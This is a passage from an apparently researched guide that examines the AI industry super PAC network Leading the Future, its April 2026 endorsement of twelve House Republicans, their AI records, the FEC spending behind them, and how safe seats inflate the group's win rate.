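Reschenthaler, of Pennsylvania, helps Emmer count votes and persuade members. Leading the Future had endorsed both men, the two most senior people in the Republican whip operation. Reschenthaler told the Ripon Society that he and Emmer hold listening sessions at which evangelicals from the South, north-eastern Republicans and libertarians argue over a bill until the leaders have something that can pass. A Republican compromise on state AI laws would probably take shape in sessions like these. He also sat on the Appropriations Committee, which sets the budgets of federal agencies, including any that Congress might ask to oversee AI. He had no prominent record on AI itself.

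John Joyce, also of Pennsylvania, has received much less attention than the four best-known names, but he may matter more to an AI law than Gill or Fry. He was vice chairman of Energy and Commerce and led the working group on data privacy. Anyone who writes a national privacy law has to decide which state laws remain in force, a decision that is also central to an AI framework.

Rich McCormick of Georgia served on Obernolte's AI task force in 2024 and sat on the Science and Armed Services committees. This is a real connection to AI policy, though the task force had 24 members and its report does not show what each contributed. Mike Haridopolos of Florida was a first-term member of Science and Financial Services, and he led the Science subcommittee on space. Both committees deal with AI, but his best-known work there concerned spaceflight.

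Brian Jack of Georgia had been Trump's White House political director. He sat on the Rules Committee, so he would vote on the terms of House debate on an AI bill. He also won a new-member seat on the Steering Committee, which assigns members to committees. A table of AI bills would not show this influence. Riley Moore of West Virginia, a former state treasurer, represented the new members in the party leadership and sat on Appropriations. Jack, Moore and Gill were close friends who had all won Trump's endorsement, and Gill shared a report that called them the "three amigos". Their friendships with each other and with the president's circle are better documented than any interest in AI.

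Rudy Yakym of Indiana is the hardest to classify. He sat on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Tax law affects AI companies through research credits and the treatment of data centre spending, but it has little to do with AI safety standards or state AI laws.

### The twelve compared

The table lists each incumbent's committee seats, as assigned by the House for the Congress that began in January 2025, and their most relevant AI action before the endorsement. "Moratorium vote" means a vote for the House bill in May 2025.

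| Member | Senior party or caucus post | Main committees | AI action before 16 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmer | Majority Whip | Financial Services | Moratorium vote |
| Fry | – | Energy and Commerce; Judiciary | Joined the working group on data privacy |
| Gill | President of the new members' class | Judiciary; Oversight; Budget | Moratorium vote |
| Haridopolos | – | Science; Financial Services | Moratorium vote |
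| Jack | New members' representative on the Steering Committee | Rules; Oversight | Moratorium vote |
| Joyce | – | Energy and Commerce (vice chairman) | Led the working group on data privacy |
| McCormick | – | Science; Armed Services | Served on the AI task force |
| Moore | New members' representative in the leadership | Appropriations | Moratorium vote |
| Obernolte | Policy Committee chairman | Energy and Commerce; Science | Co-chaired the AI task force |
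| Pfluger | Republican Study Committee chairman | Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security | Introduced a bill on terrorists' use of AI |
| Reschenthaler | Chief deputy whip | Appropriations | Moratorium vote |
| Yakym | – | Ways and Means | Moratorium vote |

Three of the twelve, Emmer, Obernolte and Reschenthaler, held party leadership posts in the ordinary sense. Pfluger is a fourth if posts in the largest caucus count, and including the posts that Gill, Jack and Moore held among the new members brings the total to seven. Seven overstates the group's influence, because every new class elects people to such posts and they carry little power over legislation.

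Four of the twelve members sat on Energy and Commerce, which is the most informative count for anyone interested in preemption. Seven sat on at least one of Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science. Emmer would be the eighth if Financial Services counts, since it has a subcommittee with AI in its name. All twelve would qualify under BGR Group's broad description.

Seven of the twelve had no prominent AI record beyond the moratorium vote. A full search of the congressional record would probably show that a few of them had cosponsored a minor bill or spoken about AI in a hearing. The number would be higher under a stricter test, because Fry and Joyce are counted as having a prominent AI record for their work on privacy, and Pfluger for a bill about terrorism. Only Obernolte had argued prominently that Congress should override state AI laws.

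Thin AI records like those of the seven were common in Congress. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a reporter at the Washington news outlet NOTUS collected members' comments and asked every member to check the result. The reporter found enough material to classify only 256 members across both chambers, 118 of them Republicans. Congress had about 270 Republicans, so more than half had said or done too little to classify even loosely. The twelve may not have been much more active on AI than their party as a whole. The comparison is rough because NOTUS accepted any telling comment as evidence, whereas the count above required a more substantial action.

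### What Newsweek's AI Policy Score can add

In September 2026, Newsweek published a numerical alternative, an AI Policy Score that runs from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, the score covers 537 members of Congress and draws on their votes, sponsored bills and public statements. Newsweek rated members in five categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centres.

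A member can score high without wanting to override state laws. On national security, for example, Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, mostly because both parties want to compete with China. A member who wants to beat China and also let states regulate chatbots could therefore score as a moderate booster. The two parties differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. But a member can easily support building data centres and not a national AI law, or the reverse. Anyone using the score to assess the twelve should look at the regulation category before the overall figure.

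The word "booster" is also too broad to identify champions. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) applied it to 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost in November, including Brian Fitzpatrick, a moderate, and Scott Perry, a hardline conservative. A label that fits so many members with such different politics probably fits most House Republicans. The threshold for the label is also unclear. In late October, Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026) gave Senator Jon Husted of Ohio a score of 3.2 and called his record on data centres mixed. Five days later, Newsweek counted him among the boosters. The 3.2 may refer to data centres alone and the label to his overall score, but the two articles give different impressions of him.

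Any such score depends on someone's judgment about how much a speech counts relative to a vote, and how to treat members who have said little. Newsweek gave no score to Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who had been in office only since July. Gill, Haridopolos, Jack and Moore had served for less than two years when Newsweek published its scores, so theirs rest on less evidence than Obernolte's. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a survey on the forum LessWrong, used AI models to find members' statements and rate them, including on how seriously they take the prospect of AI that matches human abilities. It describes summaries of people's beliefs as "inherently subjective and noisy". NOTUS made a similar admission about its own method.

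Newsweek's score also came five months after the endorsements, so it could not have guided Leading the Future's choices, and it may reflect what members did after April, such as Obernolte's draft law in June. A high score could mean that the group chose well, or equally that the member took up the cause only after the endorsement.

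## How to check the support through spending, seats and results

Leading the Future named twelve politicians in its April list but gave no dollar amounts. Public records can show whether it then spent money to support them, and whether that money could have made a difference in districts like theirs.

### How to search the filings

PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which compiles FEC data up to 11 November 2026, lists $0 in spending on candidates by Leading the Future itself, $16.3 million by American Mission and $19.7 million by Think Big. Since all twelve incumbents are Republicans, a search should start with American Mission (FEC committee number C00916692). It should also include Building the Future (C00960328), a super PAC that the network created late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. Building the Future started running advertisements only in mid-October,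 according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

Super PACs must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once they have spent $10,000 on a race, and within 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last weeks before an election. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a typical example filed on 10 June, lists payments of $101,980 and $118,636 in support of Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. It gives the date, recipient and purpose of each payment, such as "media placement / text messages". The running total of $220,617 beside each payment already includes both, so adding it to them would count the money twice.

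Committees also correct their reports, so the latest version is the one to use. In March, a super PAC in the Public First network withdrew $1 million of reported spending against the Illinois Democrat Jesse Jackson Jr. by amending every item to zero, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an activist tracker that opposes AI money in politics.

### What the twelve received

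When Leading the Future published its list, its arms had apparently spent nothing on any of the twelve. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* logs every AI super PAC expenditure up to 31 March, and none was for these members. By then, American Mission had already spent heavily on Republicans seeking open seats in Texas, where Gill and Pfluger had primaries on the same day.

Obernolte's is the clearest case of money following an endorsement. The activist tracker lists $260,000 spent by American Mission to support him on 25 May, more than five weeks after the endorsement and eight days before California's primary. That was 1.6% of American Mission's spending on all candidates. The tracker covers filings up to 22 June and lists none of the other eleven endorsed incumbents. Its comments are less reliable than the sums it copies, since it puts Obernolte's primary in March in one place and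 gives the correct date, 2 June, in another.

AI super PACs spent nothing on Gill or Pfluger during the campaign. Transformer lists eight Texas races that account for all $5.06 million of AI-linked spending in the state, and neither member's district is among them. Super PACs that Transformer calls "pro-innovation" did support another sitting Texas Republican, spending $202,539 on Nathaniel Moran's general election in the 1st district.

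Older records for several other incumbents also show no spending by the group. Citation Needed found no spending by AI or crypto committees for or against Emmer, though his August primary was still ahead. Around the time of Georgia's 19 May primaries, American Mission had spent money in three districts there, but not in Jack's or McCormick's. After Pennsylvania's primary on the same day, the only AI money Transformer found there came from super PACs that want stronger AI rules, and it went to a Democrat in the 7th district. Joyce and Reschenthaler had therefore won renomination, or at least reached the end of their primaries, without the group's help.

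PaidForPolitics' later figures list 51 candidates whom the network supported or opposed, including 21 on whom it spent more than $510,000 each. None of the twelve incumbents is among those 21, so American Mission had spent at most $510,000 on each incumbent by November, and possibly nothing.

American Mission's total gives a rough limit on its support for the group. The eleven Republicans with more than $510,000 each account for about $9.9 million of its $16.3 million. Filings collected by other trackers show at least another $2.4 million for eight more candidates, including Obernolte. This leaves about $4 million for everyone else. The nine members of the group other than Obernolte, Gill and Pfluger could not together have received much more than that, and they probably received far less, because the same money also had to cover other Republicans.

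Leading the Future may have spent money supporting Joyce. White's *Election results* lists Joyce's race under "Backing the winners", a label for safe seats in which a crypto or AI super PAC supported the favourite. This implies that one of these super PACs spent money on Joyce in the autumn, but the label covers both industries, so a reader has to check American Mission's filings before attributing the money to Leading the Future.

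| Member | District | Scheduled primary in 2026 | AI super PAC spending in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmer | Minnesota 6th | 11 August | None found by 22 June |
| Fry | South Carolina 7th | 9 June | None found by 22 June |
| Gill | Texas 26th | 3 March | None in the whole campaign |
| Haridopolos | Florida 8th | 18 August | None found by 22 June |
| Jack | Georgia 3rd | 19 May | None found by 22 June |
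| Joyce | Pennsylvania 13th | 19 May | None found by 22 June; possibly some in the autumn |
| McCormick | Georgia 7th | 19 May | None found by 22 June |
| Moore | West Virginia 2nd | 12 May | None found by 22 June |
| Obernolte | California 23rd | 2 June | $260,000 in May |
| Pfluger | Texas 11th | 3 March | None in the whole campaign |
| Reschenthaler | Pennsylvania 14th | 19 May | None found by 22 June |
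| Yakym | Indiana 2nd | 5 May | None found by 22 June |

An FEC search that finds no spending does not rule out other help. Leading the Future supported its chosen state legislators through "paid awareness campaigns" by its nonprofit, Build American AI, which did not disclose the amounts. Similar campaigns could have praised members of Congress, but there is no evidence of any for these twelve incumbents.

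### Crypto money and personal donations

Some of the twelve received money from technology companies or their executives that had nothing to do with Leading the Future. Emmer is the most important example. By the summer, 23 crypto or AI companies and people associated with them had given him $1,163,487 in direct support, about 14% of the $8.31 million he had raised. Citation Needed counted only $236,250 in contributions from AI companies and associated individuals to all candidates in Minnesota. If the two counts cover roughly the same period, at least about four-fifths of Emmer's industry money came from crypto, which fits his legislative record.

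Gill's campaign received $34,300 from the crypto firms Gemini and Winklevoss Capital Management or their executives, according to White's tracker Follow the Crypto, later renamed Tech Influence Watch. The money also came before the Texas primary, and so before the endorsement.

A donor to Leading the Future may also give personally to a member's campaign for unrelated reasons. Andreessen Horowitz invests in both crypto and AI, so a gift from one of its partners would not show which industry the donor had in mind. Adding such gifts to American Mission's spending would make the group's support for the twelve look larger than the filings justify.

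### Why the trackers disagree

Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in spending by the network across 50 races, while PaidForPolitics counts $36.0 million on 51 candidates. Citation Needed includes $2.5 million from Building the Future, which PaidForPolitics leaves out, but its figure for Think Big is $1 million lower. These two differences explain most of the gap. Their figures for American Mission, the committee that matters most for the twelve, match.

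The sources disagree more about some individuals. PaidForPolitics lists $2.3 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Citation Needed lists $5.2 million, mainly because its total includes spending by Building the Future. For Chris Gober in Texas, The Texas Tribune reported about $372,000, about half of the $748,000 in the FEC data. The Tribune's figure came from the media tracking firm AdImpact and covers the cost of airing one advertisement, while the filings cover everything American Mission bought.

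Trackers also make mistakes. In May the activist tracker raised its total for Aaron Flint, a House candidate in Montana, from $590,000 to $877,000. PaidForPolitics still listed $590,000 in November. The $287,000 increase almost exactly matches the $286,000 that the activist tracker recorded in June for Kurt Alme, a Montana Senate candidate, so the tracker may first have credited Alme's money to Flint. An error of this size would matter for the twelve, because $286,000 is more than American Mission is known to have spent on any of them.

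### The Delaware companies

Even a correct filing may not show who ultimately received the money. The Intercept found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is about four-fifths of the network's spending on candidates as the trackers count it.

Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint to the FEC on 5 May. In the complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges that American Mission and Think Big sent "virtually all" of their payments through shell companies. The law requires political committees to disclose whom they pay, and the organisation argues that naming a shell company defeats the purpose of that requirement. This is an allegation by a campaigning group, not a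 ruling by the FEC. A committee might reply that it named the company it paid and that the law does not require it to report that company's suppliers.

Anyone can still check the twelve endorsements under this arrangement, because American Mission has to report the candidate and the amount. But the arrangement can conceal who made and placed the advertisements, which matters for the rule against coordination. A super PAC and a campaign that use the same consultant may be sharing plans through that person, and outsiders can't look for this overlap if the consultant's name never appears in a filing.

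### Whether the seats were in doubt

A safe seat can still have a competitive primary, so each incumbent could have needed help in both the primary and the general election. Texas held its primary on 3 March, more than six weeks before Leading the Future endorsed Gill and Pfluger on 16 April. Ballotpedia's *Brandon Gill* lists Gill on the primary ballot. Texas holds a runoff if nobody wins a majority, and in 2026 it was on 26 May. Leading the Future would hardly have endorsed two incumbents whom voters had just rejected, so by 16 April both had almost certainly won their nominations or reached the runoff.

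The other ten still had primaries ahead, Yakym's in less than three weeks and those in Georgia and Pennsylvania in about a month. A group with $51.1 million in the bank could easily have bought advertisements in that time if it thought an ally was in trouble. American Mission bought them for Obernolte. Its apparent inactivity in the other races suggests it did not expect these incumbents to lose their primaries, though it may also have judged that its money would do more good elsewhere.

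The general elections also looked safe. All twelve had won about 60% of the vote or more in November 2024. Inside Elections' *John Joyce* rates Pennsylvania's 13th district Solid Republican for 2026, as it did in the three previous elections. Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in Minnesota's 6th Congressional District* gives Emmer's seat the same rating. The Texas Tribune's *Political novice Brandon Gill seeks to be Trump’s biggest advocate in Congress* (2024) called Gill's district "ruby red" and his election all but certain after the primary.

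Where figures are available, the challengers' finances support the same conclusion. Emmer had raised about 35 times as much as the Democrat Doug Chapin, who had $239,000. In August, Akashic's *Congressional District 13 campaign intelligence report* (2026) listed $2.10 million for Joyce and $36,700 for the Democratic nominee, Beth Farnham. Money alone does not decide elections, but a challenger with $36,700 can't run a serious advertising campaign across a congressional district. FEC candidate pages allow the same comparison for the other ten.

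Past results are less informative where the boundaries have changed. Republicans redrew the districts in Texas, which Gill and Pfluger represent, in August 2025. That November, voters in California, Obernolte's state, approved a new map that favoured Democrats. Florida was about to consider a new map when the group published its list, so the boundaries of Haridopolos' district were uncertain.

A party that redraws a state's districts to win more seats has to spread its voters more thinly, so it can lose seats in a bad year. Republicans had redrawn the 9th and 35th districts of Texas in the hope of winning them, and Democrats won both in November. A reader should therefore check ratings made after the redrawing, preferably from shortly before the election as well as from April. The April ratings show what Leading the Future could have known when it chose its candidates, and the later ones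 show how much danger those candidates were in when voting began.

### Where the network spent its general election money

The group's later spending also favoured safe seats. Sledge, writing for The Intercept, compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. This was partly because the two main networks had already spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on races whose outcome was in doubt. The 5% is a share of all the super PACs' spending on candidates, so it does not mean that they avoided competitive races throughout the year.

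Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, when its network still reported $34 million in cash. Stan, citing WIRED, put final spending on these races at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. That left just over $20 million. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had limited its spending because the public had turned against AI. It may also have been saving money for later fights, or concluded that primaries offer better value because fewer people vote in them.

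Tech Influence Watch divides races in more detail. It counts a race as competitive if raters list it as Toss-up or Lean, and sorts the rest by whether the money helped the favourite or the underdog. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) used this method and found that most of the races in which the crypto and AI industries spent money were safe, but that nearly three-quarters of their money went to competitive ones. This differs so much from Sledge's 5% because White combined the two industries. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, far more than Leading the Future spent on all its candidates.

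### The November results

Joyce won, and White records that the race was called at 9:16 pm Eastern time on election night, a little over an hour after polls closed in Pennsylvania. Emmer must have won too, since House Republicans then chose him as whip for the next Congress.

The other ten probably also kept their seats. Newsweek counted 15 House Republicans who lost in November, fewer than one in ten of those who sought re-election. Five of the 15 were Brian Fitzpatrick, Scott Perry, Bryan Steil, Gabe Evans and Bill Huizenga, none of whom was among the twelve. Members who had won 60% of the vote two years earlier should have been safer than the average Republican, even in a year when Democrats won the House. But the ten can't be counted as wins until they are checked against the certified results that each state publishes.

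### Why a win rate can mislead

If all twelve won, Leading the Future could truthfully announce that everyone in its first round of endorsements had been re-elected. Their wins would be almost no evidence of the group's influence, because these incumbents would very probably have won without the endorsement.

The record of the crypto network Fairshake shows how much safe seats can raise a win rate. A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White's total of 84 wins in 92 races differs slightly from Fairshake's count but gives nearly the same overall rate.

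Endorsing safe candidates raises a group's win rate without making it any better at winning competitive races. If a group wins *w* of *n* competitive races and then adds *s* certain wins, its rate rises from *w*/*n* to (*w* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*). Fairshake won 10 of 18 competitive races, or 56%. Adding twelve safe incumbents, as many as Leading the Future endorsed in April, would raise that to 22 of 30, or 73%. Adding all 74 favourites raises it to 84 of 92, or 91%.

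Another method is to compare the number of wins with the number a forecaster would have expected. If each of the twelve had a 97% chance, the expected number would be 11.6, so a perfect record would beat expectations by less than half a seat. One upset in a close race would count for more than those twelve easy wins combined, but it would not prove that the group's money caused the upset.

Weighting wins by money also helps, because a group can spend very little on each safe candidate. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost. For Leading the Future and its two main arms, PaidForPolitics calculated that 69% of the $6.8 million spent in called general election races backed the winner. That figure leaves out Building the Future, which apparently spent most of its $2.5 million on Darline Graham, who lost. Including that money would lower the share to roughly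 half.

White calls the practice a "back the winners" strategy and argues that groups use it to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their success rate. They can do this with endorsements as well as spending. In 2024, the advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning. White is a persistent critic of both industries, but anyone can check these numbers, and the same pattern would be misleading if a pro-regulation group used it.

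Leading the Future's twelve incumbents fit the pattern well, but that does not show that the group chose them to improve its record. A charge of padding would be justified only if the group advertised a success rate that included them, and it is not known to have done so.

In its best-known defence of its 2026 record, made in April, the group cited the primary victories it had claimed in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Moffatt told Fox News that this success had allowed the group to expand. Primaries are a fairer test than the re-election of safe incumbents, because the primary usually decides who wins an open seat in a strongly Republican district. American Mission supported Gober, Tom Sell, Jessica Steinmann and Jace Yarbrough in Republican primaries or runoffs in Texas, and all four won in November. Its candidate in North Carolina, Laurie Buckhout, won the primary but lost to the Democratic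 incumbent, Don Davis.

The effect of the money is uncertain even in the primaries that American Mission's candidates won. The group may have chosen candidates who were already ahead, and Trump had endorsed some of its other choices before it spent anything on them. Polls from before the advertising began, or a comparison with similar candidates who received no help, would make its influence easier to judge.

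## How to compare the list with the group's other choices

Leading the Future endorsed or spent money on many other politicians in 2026, including Democrats and state legislators. Its list of twelve is informative about House Republicans only where the group treated them differently from the others, for example by choosing members with more power or spending less on them.

### The second round of 22 May

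Five weeks after the first list, the group endorsed ten more House Republicans. Seven were seeking re-election and three were running for the Senate.

| Member | State | Post or main committee | Office sought | American Mission spending found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Scalise | Louisiana | Majority Leader | House | None by 22 June |
| Brett Guthrie | Kentucky | Chairman, Energy and Commerce | House | None by 22 June |
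| French Hill | Arkansas | Chairman, Financial Services | House | None by 22 June |
| Richard Hudson | North Carolina | Chairman of the party's House campaign committee | House | None by 22 June |
| Julie Fedorchak | North Dakota | Energy and Commerce | House | None by 22 June |
| Michael Baumgartner | Washington | Judiciary | House | None by 22 June |
| Lance Gooden | Texas | Judiciary | House | None in the whole campaign |
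| Andy Barr | Kentucky | Financial Services | Senate | $883,000 |
| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma | Ways and Means | Senate | At least $474,000 |
| Julia Letlow | Louisiana | Appropriations | Senate | $1.2 million |

The second group was more senior than the first. It included two chairmen of full committees, while the first had none. One of the two was Guthrie, whose committee would handle a preemption bill first. The second group also included Scalise, who scheduled bills for the House floor as Majority Leader. Leading the Future evidently did not announce its allies in order of importance.

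Leading the Future did not endorse the members with the strongest AI records first. Baumgartner had introduced a bill in September 2025 to bar most state regulation of AI for five years, but the group did not endorse him until the second round. Of the twelve members in the first round, only Obernolte had taken as clear a public position on preemption.

American Mission spent about $2.6 million on the three Senate candidates, Letlow, Barr and Hern, or 16% of everything it spent on candidates. All three were House incumbents seeking Senate seats they did not hold. PaidForPolitics lists the sums for Letlow and Barr. Hern's total combines the $220,617 that American Mission reported in June with a further $252,901 on 2 July, which Citation Needed lists under *Recent expenditures*.

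Barr's case shows why the date of an endorsement is a poor guide to when support began. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that American Mission had spent $676,000 on Barr by 11 May. Barr won the Senate primary on 19 May by 64% to 28%, and Leading the Future endorsed him in its second round three days later.

On 10 November, after Republicans had lost the House, their members chose Jim Jordan of Ohio over Scalise as leader for the next Congress. *House Republicans Elect Jim Jordan to Lead Their Fight in Next Congress* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports a vote of 106 to 73. Jordan chaired the Judiciary Committee, which covers much of liability law, and was in neither round.

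### Republicans running for open seats

Leading the Future had been spending money on Republican newcomers for months before it endorsed any of the twelve incumbents. Transformer's log of filings shows that by 31 March American Mission had spent about $3.2 million on six Republicans who did not hold the seats they were running for: Chris Gober, Clay Fuller, Tom Sell, Jessica Steinmann, Laurie Buckhout and Jace Yarbrough.

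The group also named sums in advance for many of these candidates, which it did not do for the twelve together. In April it pledged money for Jim Kingston, Aaron Flint and Chris McGowan. In late May it told Fox News that it would spend $2 million on three Senate races and $750,000 on two House primaries, those of Obernolte and Amanda McKinney, a newcomer seeking an open seat in Washington state. It said the House money reflected the importance of backing "proven legislative champions", a phrase that fits Obernolte better than McKinney.

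| Pledge | Candidates | Sum pledged | Spending found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Fuller | $500,000 | $687,000 |
| 6 April | Kingston, Flint and McGowan | $1.5 million | $1.55 million |
| Late May | Letlow, Hern and Kurt Alme | $2 million | About $2.0 million |
| Late May | Obernolte and McKinney | $750,000 | About $1.04 million |

The group met or roughly met all four pledges, so its silence about money on 16 April probably meant that it did not plan to spend much on the twelve. But candidates covered by a joint pledge can receive very different amounts. Kingston received $960,000 and Flint $590,000, together more than the $1.5 million promised for three people. No spending on McGowan appears in the filings that the activist tracker had logged by 22 June, and McGowan is not among the 21 candidates who received the most.

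Kingston was one of six Republicans seeking the seat that Buddy Carter was leaving to run for the Senate, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *U.S. House District 1* (2026). Coastal Courier's *Liberty voters back primary winners, leaders* (2026) reports that he won nearly 52.4% of the vote on 19 May, just over the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. With a margin that small, $960,000 of advertising could have spared him a runoff.

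Other advantages could also explain Kingston's result. Club for Growth (2026), a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, had endorsed him on 31 March and put more than $275,000 into the race with its affiliates. Trump also endorsed Kingston, whose father had held the same seat for 22 years. The result does not show which of these mattered, or whether Kingston would have won a runoff anyway.

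Flint also won his primary. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates the network backed had won their primaries by early July, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., an Illinois Democrat, had lost. Houston Gaines, a Trump-endorsed Republican in Georgia's 10th district, won outright on the same day as Kingston after American Mission spent $261,555 on his campaign.

By November, eleven Republicans had received more than $510,000 each from American Mission. Ten of them did not hold the seat they were seeking at the time. The exception was Darline Graham, a senator from South Carolina, who had taken office only in July. Sitting House Republicans therefore usually received an endorsement without spending, while Republicans trying to win a new office usually received money.

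### Democrats and state legislators

The group also endorsed House Democrats. On 8 April, eight days before its Republican list, it backed Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Sam Liccardo and Jimmy Gomez of California, Yvette Clarke of New York and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, according to a Politico report that the activist tracker cites. It added Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres on 8 May. All eight were incumbents, so the group endorsed sitting members of both parties.

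The network spent far more on the Democrats it endorsed than on the House Republican incumbents. By 22 June, Think Big, its Democratic arm, had spent about $2.3 million on four of the eight endorsed Democrats: about $1.1 million on Torres, $638,000 on Menendez and just over $290,000 each on Hoyle and Clarke. The two Republican rounds included 19 members seeking re-election to the House, and the same records show spending on only one of them, Obernolte, who received $260,000 in support.

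The risk of losing a primary could explain part of this gap. Democrats who accept help from the AI industry may also face more criticism for it from other Democrats, and so need more protection. Yet the group paid for advertisements for Hoyle, who won her primary with 78% of the vote, which suggests that she was not in serious danger. The group seems to have been more willing to spend on friendly Democratic incumbents than on friendly Republican ones.

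Between April and June, however, Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its Republican arm, American Mission, and its Democratic arm, Think Big, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But over the whole campaign, Think Big used $8.2 million of its money to oppose Alex Bores, so it spent only about $11.5 million supporting Democrats, while American Mission spent $16.3 million supporting Republicans.

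Josh Vlasto used much the same arguments for the Democrats as Zac Moffatt did for the Republicans. In a statement to Axios on 8 May, he said the candidates would work for a national framework that created jobs, won the race against China and protected children. He also said they believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside", a phrase that would have been less suitable for introducing a list of Republicans in Breitbart.

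The state endorsements of 23 April differ more from the twelve because state legislators cannot vote on a federal framework, but they can pass or block the state laws it would replace. The Hill named 18 endorsed Republicans in eight states, including the Speakers of the Florida and Michigan Houses, Daniel Perez and Matt Hall. A Speaker can often stop a bill before it reaches a vote, so endorsing these two resembles endorsing Emmer and Scalise in Washington. The group said it would soon announce endorsements of Democratic state legislators too.

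Florida seems to have been a particular priority. KERA News (2026), which called the state a hotspot in the fight over AI rules, reported that the network funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor. The state's outgoing governor, Ron DeSantis, was one of the most prominent Republican opponents of overriding state AI laws.

### Republicans who defended state AI laws

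*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described Republicans as "openly split" by November 2025, when the administration was again trying to block state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was the best-known opponent in the House. She had voted for the 2025 bill containing the moratorium, but later said she had not known about that clause and would have opposed the bill because of it. In November, she wrote on X that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI". Her objection was about states' rights, so it would apply to a good federal law almost as much as to a bad one.

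All but one Senate Republican voted to remove the moratorium, but Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had opposed it more strongly than most. Hawley argued that states should be free to try different approaches. Blackburn wanted to protect laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to imitate a musician's voice, until Congress passed its own protections. A strong enough federal law could satisfy Blackburn, but Hawley's federalism argument is harder to answer.

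In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also wrote to the party's leaders in Congress, asking them to drop the moratorium because it would take away the states' power to protect their residents. Some social conservatives distrusted the people behind the policy. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, represented Big Tech and had interests at odds with those of Trump's voters. Toscano wanted the president to listen to religious Americans, workers and campaigners for child safety.

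A Republican could clash with the White House over AI legislation and still win. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, had written an AI transparency bill that the administration pressed him to drop. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. Leading the Future had given its state endorsement in Utah to Senator Daniel McCay.

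None of the 22 House Republicans in the two rounds had campaigned prominently against preemption. This is weak evidence that the group screened out opponents, because most of the best-known opponents were not eligible. Greene had left Congress in January 2026, Hawley was not up for election, Blackburn was running for governor, and the governors were not members of the House. The two House Republicans who voted against the 2025 bill, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio, objected mainly to its effect on the deficit, so their votes are not evidence of their views on AI.

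American Mission spent $687,000 to help Fuller win the special election for Greene's old seat. This may have replaced a critic of preemption with an ally. But Greene had already decided to leave, and the group also supported newcomers in many districts whose previous members had not opposed it.

### The Republicans whom Public First supported

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of the rival network Public First. He told Deseret News (2026) that there should be "reasonable guidelines for AI development". Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists eight Republicans the committee had supported by 1 December.

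| Candidate | Seat in Congress in spring 2026 | Spending in support |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | None | $1.49 million |
| Celeste Maloy | House, Utah | $999,000 |
| Rhett Marques | None | $960,000 |
| Alexandra Mealer | None | $905,000 |
| Scott Singer | None | $857,000 |
| Kevin Hern | House, Oklahoma | $808,000 |
| John Cowan | None | $759,000 |
| Pete Ricketts | Senate, Nebraska | $263,000 |

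None of the twelve is on this list. This may have less to do with policy than it seems, since both networks spent mainly on Republicans who were not yet in Congress, and most of the twelve had no serious contest to spend on. Maloy did face a serious primary, against the former state legislator Phil Lyman.

Hern was the only Republican in either round whom both networks supported. Defending Our Values reported its $808,000 about ten days before Leading the Future endorsed him, and American Mission began spending in June. Hern was already the front-runner for the Senate nomination and had Trump's support. Each network may have wanted a future senator's goodwill, so its backing does not show which kind of federal law he would favour.

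The two networks' policies also allow such cases. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who heads Public First Action, one network's nonprofit, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. In February, the nonprofit ran an advertisement supporting two of Blackburn's bills, one of which would write Trump's call for a national framework into law, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). That network thus promoted the Republican who had led the vote against the moratorium and also wanted a national law.

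Public First planned to send candidates a questionnaire on subjects such as transparency, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state power. If it published the answers, readers would learn more about how the candidates differ than they do from Leading the Future's phrase "engaged with the industry". But a candidate who wants the money has a reason to give the expected answers.

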